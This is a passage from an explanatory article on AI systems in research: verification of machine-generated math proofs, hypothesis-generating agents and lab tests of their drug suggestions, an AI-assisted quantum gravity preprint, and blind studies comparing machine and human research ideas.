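The first withdrawals came a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 other manuscripts. *Scientific American* credited outside experts with catching the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

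By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to figures from OpenAI's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outside checks were incomplete, and nobody has reported reading the whole collection. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the results. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

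One manuscript claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis makes the stronger claim that every zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If the proof of the full hypothesis announced in November is correct, the manuscript's claim must also be true, but its own argument could still be wrong.

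OpenAI published how many problems the model had attempted, but Sutherland wants to see the ones it failed to solve, which would help mathematicians tell which kinds of question are beyond it. The Economist mentions speculation that the manuscripts are a by-product of training on problems with checkable answers. If so, that might be why OpenAI released so many results with so little explanation.

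### Certifying the statement

Later claims were checked better. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof is meant to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. Five outside physicists compared the statement in the Lean code with the original problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the code, about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But they kept the 1,147-page written proof private and said they did not claim to understand it fully.

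Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days later, as 17 million lines of Lean. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Sutherland and at least three other mathematicians ran the check successfully, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library jointly certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Their certificate contradicts Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, which says that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed the statement. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right.

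By late November no person, including Alpöge, had read all of it. He said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense.

### New concepts or old ones

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it. Mathematicians had hardly doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many had already published theorems that assume it. They hoped a proof would give them an idea they could use elsewhere. Maynard and Gómez-Serrano said much the same about Navier–Stokes in September, when neither could extract much insight from OpenAI's paper.

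A concept could still be there, hidden by bad writing. FunSearch's researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs it wrote for a problem related to cap sets, and used it to search more efficiently and get a better result. That program was short enough to read, whereas 17 million lines are too many.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, tried to measure the difference between human and machine proofs directly. When the same reasoning occurs many times in a proof, a mathematician can shorten the proof by proving that reasoning once as a lemma and referring back to it. Aryal calculated how much each proof could be shortened this way and how much of that saving its author had made. The share achieved was 31% for 96 projects from OpenAI's library and 73% for mathlib, the main Lean library, which people have built up over years. For proofs that used no automated tools,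 the shares were 55% and 86%. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

A good lemma is a small concept, so these figures suggest that the models are worse than people at choosing which pieces of reasoning are worth naming. The comparison is a little unfair, because mathlib's contributors polish their proofs so that others can reuse them, while OpenAI calls its manuscripts raw research data. It also measures how the proofs are organised, and a badly organised proof can still contain an original idea.

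Several mathematicians think the systems mainly make powerful use of what people already know. In January 2026, before the autumn's results, Tao compared AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test but doesn't understand the concept deeply. Bloom had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas humans couldn't, and said he would be surprised if that happened soon. But Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics began the day OpenAI released its manuscripts.

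The Riemann proof is probably the strongest evidence against Tao's comparison, at least for newer models. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, but he says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. If specialists confirm that those steps were unfamiliar, Claude did more than apply known techniques. Alpöge expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

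A model may also have chosen some of its own questions, a task Hassabis and Wolf consider the harder part of science. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in OpenAI's manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. But a model could produce odd questions by varying existing ones, so it matters whether mathematicians find the answers useful.

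The Yang–Mills problem may offer a cleaner test. The part OpenAI claims to have proved builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a mathematical physicist who helped formulate the official problem, calls the proof a very important milestone, but believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The remaining part is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable body of work that a machine could build on for this part, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

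## Discoveries in the laboratory and other empirical fields

Software can check a formal proof in hours, but someone has to run an experiment to establish whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, or find a document to establish who drew an unsigned sketch in 1808. AI systems can now suggest ideas in such fields far faster than people can test them, so a lot depends on who chooses which ideas to test and what they compare the results with.

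### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist, a system from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. It consists of several agents that run on the same language model with different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how it works once a scientist has typed in a research goal:

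1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. A reflection agent acts as referee. It quickly discards obvious failures, then searches for earlier work and checks the assumptions behind each remaining hypothesis one at a time.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time, after a simulated debate if both rank highly.
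4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading hypotheses and enters the results as new competitors.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The language model itself does not change. Whatever the system learns during a run, it keeps as text.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

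E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the largest possible change. With K = 32, a common choice in chess, a newcomer that beats another newcomer rises from 1,200 to 1,216. If it instead beats a leader rated 1,600, it gains about 29 points.

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the ratings of its best hypotheses kept rising as it used more computing time. These tournament ratings record only which hypotheses the ranking agent chose over others, so one would come top even if all of them were false. The result is therefore not directly comparable to the plateau that Raileanu described, because her agents' scores came from running experiments.

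Human experts were less impressed with Co-Scientist than its ratings might suggest. Biologists compared its output with that of three ordinary language models on 11 problems they had posed, and ranked it first overall. But its average rank was 2.36 out of four, and random ranking would average 2.5. They gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the sample was too small for reliable conclusions.

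### Three drugs out of five

In the main laboratory test, the researchers looked for new uses for existing drugs. They gave Co-Scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs, and chose acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, for the experiments. Oncologists picked five of the system's top thirty candidates, and laboratory staff tested them on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-leukaemic cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

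Binimetinib did best, reaching half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. It was also the least original suggestion, because a phase II trial had already tested it in AML patients and found little benefit. Those patients had relapsed or resistant disease and had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead, which may be worth trying. But a drug that works very well in a dish can still work poorly in people, as this one did in the trial.

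In a later round, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tried against AML, even in a laboratory, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three from its list. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect, but KIRA6, which blocks the protein IRE1α, strongly affected one type of leukaemia cell.

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 for half its maximum effect (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
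| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and TK6, but HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the non-leukaemic TK6 cells, so a dose that harmed them would harm TK6 more. The researchers suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, a new hypothesis that needs its own test. Other scientists had already studied IRE1α in AML, and Co-Scientist found their work and rated its own idea as only moderately novel.

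Three of the five drugs succeeded, but five is a tiny sample. Even if the drugs had been chosen at random from the system's suggestions, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Gottweis and colleagues also did not test, for comparison, drugs chosen by specialised methods for finding new uses or drugs that the oncologists would have picked without Co-Scientist. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much the system added.

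A smaller test of Co-Scientist concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three of its top hypotheses. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug Co-Scientist recommended reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown models of human liver. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat a cancer.

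The last test used a question that researchers had answered but not yet published, about how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. The DNA spreads by attaching to the tails of various viruses, and Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. This was a small version of Hassabis's Einstein test, with the same risk that the question contained hints. Choosing the question may also have been much of the work.

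### Connecting what people already know

Nature published the Co-Scientist paper and a paper on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, on 19 May 2026, Nature Asia reports. FutureHouse's researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, but Robin analysed the results and used them to choose what to try next, so it took part in more of the research than Co-Scientist did.

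Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, performed best of the drugs they tested. FutureHouse's team acknowledges in *Robin* (2025) that others had suggested this class of drugs, ROCK inhibitors, for the wet form of the disease, but claims to be the first to suggest them for the dry form because they help clear debris. The team also says that its data-analysis agent relies heavily on prompts from experts. As with Co-Scientist's suggestions, the next step would be more laboratory work and then trials in patients.

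Robin's proposal of ripasudil is a clear case of what Boden called combinational creativity. People made such discoveries from the literature before language models existed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. One group of papers described what the oil does to blood and another described what goes wrong in the disease, but the two groups hardly cited each other. Robin's proposal is a modest counterexample, from outside mathematics, to Wolf's claim that language models had never made new knowledge this way.

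Historian Mark Humphries of Wilfrid Laurier University asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who drew an unsigned 1808 sketchbook held in a Yale library. According to Inc. Russia, the model took 22 minutes to name the Viscount de Chabot, a French aristocrat. A footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution led to archival documents that historians of Canada hardly knew. Humphries ordered the documents himself and found a diary entry for 18 June 1808 in which de Chabot described drawing Fort St Joseph, one of the places in the sketchbook.

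IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Humphries also compared the handwriting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had named the same man but did not find the diary. A name alone would have been a plausible guess, but the diary gave Humphries something to check. The answer was in a sense already in the human record, since de Chabot had written it down, but the connection between his diary and the drawings was new.

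### Robots that run the experiments

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot that automated the whole cycle of research on yeast. It formed hypotheses from a computer model, designed and ran experiments, and interpreted the results. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in the cell. People had chosen the subject and written the model, so Adam could only form hypotheses that the model could express.

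Ross King, one of Adam's creators, has since led the development of a system that combines laboratory robots with language models, working with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Euronews, the system began with a database of about 60,000 known relations between yeast's traits, physiology and metabolism, and produced nearly 2,000 testable predictions about how nutrients affect growth and resistance to stress. It then chose controls, wrote step-by-step instructions for the machines, analysed the measurements and revised failed hypotheses.

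The figure of 2,000 measures how much the system can propose, not its discoveries. Antena 3 does not report how many predictions the robots tested or confirmed. Yeast suits this approach because it grows quickly and cheaply and scientists know it well. King expects people to keep setting priorities and interpreting results in a wider context.

Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one combined Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, the start-up's platform for running its robotic laboratory, and asked the system to pick a promising research direction itself. It chose a way of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from between them, and proposed doing several steps in one vessel. Drug developers often need such carbon bonds. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and the robots carried them out.

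Inc. Russia reports that most of the reactions failed at first. Chemists worked out that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the system correct the conditions. The project eventually produced 52 compounds in 31 days. It used a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. If chemists already had a more expensive reagent for this purpose, the basic reaction was probably not new, and the system's contribution was a cheaper and simpler way of doing it.

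Of the 52 compounds, 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. This is limited evidence that they are new, because catalogues list what companies sell, not everything chemists have made. Confirming that a compound is new would require a search of the scientific literature and patents. New molecules are also fairly easy to make, since chemists can vary a known one almost endlessly. The method matters more than the compounds, but nobody has yet tested whether it works at an industrial scale.

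### An enzyme system with two histories

Credit is even harder to assign when scientists give a model unpublished results. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

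Both accounts could be true. Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped, and a group can study something for four years and still miss an important point. But if the group had already reached the main conclusion, the discovery was theirs, however well Claude explained or extended it. Laboratory tests could show that the enzymes work as described, but not who had the idea. Establishing that would require dated laboratory notes and a full record of what Claude had seen. Buckmaster raised a similar question about OpenAI and his drafts on fluid equations, and checking the mathematics could not answer it either.

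### A theory of quantum gravity

In theoretical physics, AI has produced a much more ambitious claim, but there is no experiment to test it. Physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and the other forces. In September 2025 Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as AGI. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

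On 25 November 2026 a preprint appeared that proposed a solution for empty space. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, writes that he developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI provided the computing power. He gives Stanford University as his affiliation and also works at OpenAI, as Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports. His approach has four main steps:

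1. Take two events, one after the other, and consider the region that signals can reach from the earlier event and still get from there to the later one. This region is called a causal diamond, and its edges are paths of light.
2. Solve the equations that restrict which gravitational fields can exist on those edges. This leaves only variables that can change independently.
3. Pair each variable q with a momentum p, and replace the classical relation {q, p} = 1 with the quantum relation qp − pq = iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
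4. Calculate how each diamond can pass from one state to another, then join diamonds into a larger spacetime by summing over the states on their shared boundaries.

Physicists usually calculate with small ripples on a fixed spacetime and expand the answer in powers of Newton's constant G, which leads to infinities they cannot remove. Chandrasekaran calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He gets a finite answer, though he would have got an infinite one by expanding in G first. A simple integral, which is not from his preprint, behaves in the same way:

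∫₁^∞ dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

The answer is finite for any positive G. Expanding the expression inside the integral gives 1/k − G + G²k − …, and integrating even the first term gives infinity. An infinity can therefore come from the approximation rather than the theory. A finite calculation does not settle whether this is true of gravity, which is a much harder question.

Chandrasekaran also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations at low energies. These are useful checks, but he and the model had the answers in advance. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, points out that general relativity explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists still wanted a new prediction. Astronomers confirmed one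 when they measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919. Chandrasekaran's theory offers nothing anyone can measure at present, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that several researchers dismissed the preprint. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thought it came nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called it worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims, none of which had held up. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer thought it overlapped with earlier work and contained no testable hypothesis.

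Woit's record of failed theories is a good reason to expect this one to fail, but it does not identify a mistake. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a more specific critique. General relativity requires that physical results do not depend on the choice of coordinates. According to the critic, Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. The critic also says that Chandrasekaran does not show that his way of solving the classical equations leads to only one quantum theory. Xataka adds that a footnote describes one step in the argument about the states inside a diamond as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

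Others were more positive. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri called it an interesting project and said it contained work that would have taken years before AI. He thought it would have attracted less excitement but also less hostility without AI. Altman praised Chandrasekaran's confidence and courage, which is not an assessment of the physics. Oppenheim has a competing interest too, since he defends a rival theory. He said Claude found more than ten problems when he used it to review the preprint, but somebody would have to check those as well.

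Even if the theory is right, the idea may not have been Astra's. When Chandrasekaran discussed another project in October, he said that the scientist chooses the question, makes the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, try other approaches and revise arguments. If he worked the same way here, the theory's success would show that AI can greatly speed up a theorist's work, but would not meet the test that Altman and Deutsch discussed.

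### The price of a check

Narrower problems in physics have been easier to assess. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and three colleagues used OpenAI's models on a question about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Strominger chose a problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve but that was easy to state precisely. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing a paper.

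Proof software can do part of such work, though it cannot test whether nature follows a theory. According to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI, worked with Astra on a way to define certain particles mathematically on a grid of points, and had Astra check parts of the argument in Lean.

| Work | What the machine did | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
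| Author of the sketchbook | Named him in 22 minutes | Ordered documents and compared handwriting |
| Gluon formula | Proved it in 12 hours | A week of calculation and writing |
| Spread of antibiotic resistance | Explained it in 2 days | Compared it with their own unpublished experiments |
| New way to join carbon atoms | Planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes | Robotic tests and corrections by chemists, within 31 days |
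| Quantum gravity | Months of calculations with a physicist | No experiment available |

Suppose testing an idea costs c and a share p of the ideas are good. If the test is reliable, finding one good idea costs c/p on average. Ranking ideas well enough to raise p from 1% to 10% among those tested cuts this cost by nine-tenths, while generating ten times as many ideas of the same quality doesn't reduce it. Co-Scientist's tournament is therefore valuable only if it raises the share of good ideas among those tested. Gottweis and colleagues tested only candidates that the tournament ranked highly, so they could not tell whether lower-ranked ones would have done worse. Testing a few of those too would be a simple way to find out.

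Checks on a model's ideas can also be wrong. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (December 2025), Oppenheim criticised a published physics paper by Steve Hsu, whose main idea came from GPT-5. Oppenheim argued that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years, and later that the model's approach was also flawed. If he is right, the journal's reviewers missed both problems.

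People can also mark an AI's correct answers wrong. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that physicists who wrote 50 unpublished research problems to test AI models initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found the errors in their own solutions. Astra solved 49 of the problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers estimated that a world-class expert would need most of a day for each one. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude for a research project, also needed expert knowledge to judge its work. In *vibe physics*, he calls the model impressively capable but sloppy. As models improve, fewer people will be able to find their mistakes, and those people's time will become more valuable.

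Better data about failed experiments could reduce the work of checking ideas. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist relies on freely available papers and rarely sees experiments that did not work, because scientists seldom publish them. It may therefore recommend ideas that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned. A robotic laboratory can record every failure, including the many reactions that did not work for Molecule.one. A system that learned from such records might choose better experiments, even if it did not produce more ideas.

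## Blind comparisons of machine and human research ideas

A laboratory test can show that a machine's suggestion works, but not whether a person would have had a better one. To find that out, researchers mix work by machines and people, hide who produced which, and ask judges to score it. The results range from a large lead for machines to rejection of their papers, partly because the studies compare very different things.

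### Proposals on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison between a language model and expert researchers. They chose a narrow field, better ways to word instructions to language models, because such ideas are cheap to test. Forty-nine researchers, most of them doctoral students, each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors. They had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

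The machine's proposals came from an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, it worked in four steps:

1. It searched for up to 120 related papers and kept the most relevant.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas, drawing on the titles and abstracts of ten papers at a time.
3. It discarded any idea that closely resembled an earlier one, which left about 200.
4. It compared the survivors in pairs over five rounds, gave each winner a point and put forward those with the most points.

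Si also picked a second set of machine proposals himself, in case the agent had failed to pick the best ones. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten machine proposals from the human ones were right half the time. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals and scored them from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human proposals | Machine proposals | Machine proposals picked by Si |
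|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine's lead in novelty held up whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

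One objection is that the human proposals were weak. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, close to the middle. The agent submitted between 4 and 11 of its roughly 200 distinct ideas on each topic. The study therefore compared an ordinary idea from each researcher with the few percent of ideas that the agent ranked highest. This handicapped the researchers, though not entirely unfairly, since the ability to write thousands of ideas with little effort is a real advantage of machines.

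The scores were also unreliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to predict which ideas the other would rank near the top or bottom. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gives 66% for reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who judge finished papers. Averaging many blind reviews still gives a fair comparison between groups of ideas, but a high score for any single idea means little. The overall scores also correlated with excitement and novelty but hardly at all with feasibility, so a striking proposal that could never work might have done well.

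### Twelve minutes per problem

Machines had a much larger lead over people who were not specialists. For *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recruited 462 people, just over half of them students, and divided them into teams of three or six. Each team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for a problem. Two problems were about society, two were about business and two were deliberately odd, such as how to cope with a pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry". Teams of language model agents discussed the same six problems. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

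They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their own group's average. The machine teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, and s was about 0.097, so d was 1.50. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 1.50 would mean that a randomly chosen machine idea outscored a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. The lead in novelty that Si and colleagues found was smaller, with a d of about 0.57 if each idea counts once. On the same assumption, the machine's idea would be the more novel of a random pair about 66% of the time.

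Almost all of the machines' lead came from novelty, since their ideas scored about the same as human ones for usefulness. The lead also depended little on teamwork among agents. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, far ahead of the human teams, and the best arrangement of several agents scored 0.345.

This is good evidence that models can come up with unusual answers quickly better than most people can. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the participants weren't experts on supply chains or plastic waste and couldn't go away and read about them. GPT-4.1 also rewrote every idea as a paragraph of about 100 words before the judges saw it. That hid differences in style, but it might have favored ideas from a similar model over ideas that a rushed team had barely explained.

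The machine ideas may also have been repetitive. Hu and colleagues removed only 20 of the 4,740 for being identical to others or irrelevant, so the same unusual plan could have scored well several times in different words. Si and colleagues had found that all but about 200 of every 4,000 ideas from their agent were near-duplicates. A model can therefore be more original than any one person and still offer less variety than a group of people.

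Nobody tried any of the ideas, either. In one highly rated discussion about plastic waste, the agents moved from financial incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and finally to living organisms. A judge can see that this is unusual but can only guess whether it would reduce plastic waste.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) replaced some of that guesswork with experiments. They randomly assigned proposals from the 2024 study to 43 experienced researchers, within each person's preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 a machine idea, without being told which. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent about 100 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed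 the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas after execution | Machine ideas as proposals | Machine ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects those differences could have been chance. When each review was counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty, though reviews of the same project are not really independent. The experiment shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but it is only weak evidence that the human ideas came out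 ahead.

An idea can look good as a proposal and fail when tested because reviewers of the proposal have to imagine the result. Suppose a proposal says that a model should translate each question into three languages and accept an answer only if all three versions agree. A reviewer who has never seen this may find it both new and promising, but an experiment might show that asking the question three times in English works just as well. In a passage quoted by *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Si and colleagues similarly explain that reviewers of proposals often speculate, while reviewers of finished work always consider what the experiments found.

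Like Co-Scientist, the agent had no access to unpublished failures, so some of its ideas may also have looked new only because the people who had tried them and failed never wrote them up. An experienced researcher may know from failed projects or gossip which ideas to avoid.

The one-point drop in novelty is more surprising, because the central idea had not changed. Reviewers may have judged the proposals partly by their ambitious descriptions, and the papers by the method as implemented.

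Some of the fall in other scores was probably due to chance. The machine ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, while machine proposals in the original study averaged about 5.5. A sample that scores unusually high by chance tends to score lower when measured again. This could account for roughly half a point of the 1.9 points that the machine ideas lost on effectiveness. It accounts for little or none of the fall in novelty, because the sample's novelty score had started close to the average.

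The researchers who received machine ideas also worked fewer hours, an average of 94 compared with 113 for the others. But reviewers thought both groups followed their proposals about equally closely and wrote equally good code, so careless work is an unlikely explanation.

### The AI Scientist and its referees

People did all the work after the idea stage in that study. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, worked with academic researchers on a system that does every stage itself. The original version, from 2024, is the one Foerster helped to write about before he turned to human-AI teams. Later versions of the AI Scientist work as a pipeline:

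1. Idea: a language model proposes a hypothesis and searches the literature for earlier versions of it.
2. Code: it writes a program to test the hypothesis. The first system started from templates that people had written, and its successor does without them.
3. Experiment: it runs several variants of the program, repairs those that crash and builds on the most promising, so the experiments branch out like a tree.
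4. Paper: it plots the results and writes them up in the format of a conference paper.
5. Review: another model scores the paper as a referee would.

In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one passed peer review, a first for a paper written entirely by AI. Its scores were 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. In March 2026 *Nature* published a paper about the system, written by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rather than by the system.

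Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the standard at a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference, is substantially lower than at the main conference, though not trivial. This workshop specialised in ideas that had failed in instructive ways, and the successful paper reported that a proposed training method did not help. People had also chosen which three papers to submit.

Luck could have played a large part, since there were three attempts. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about two times in three. Referees are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

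Other companies have reported similar successes. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute that had three of four papers accepted in double-blind review, in which referees and authors don't know each other's names. People contributed to those papers to varying degrees. A company that can generate papers easily can submit many and announce only the acceptances, so a system's acceptance rate is more informative than a single acceptance. The AI Scientist's rate of one in three was at least disclosed.

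### Judges who had already answered the question

Because of these problems with peer review, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave up blind review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and looked for the best-informed judges they could find. They gave an agent the central question of each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's work.

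One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, additional money for computing and full internet access.

Neither paper came close to acceptance. The reviewers gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering almost without help, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they handled the results badly. The agent working on data detection tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

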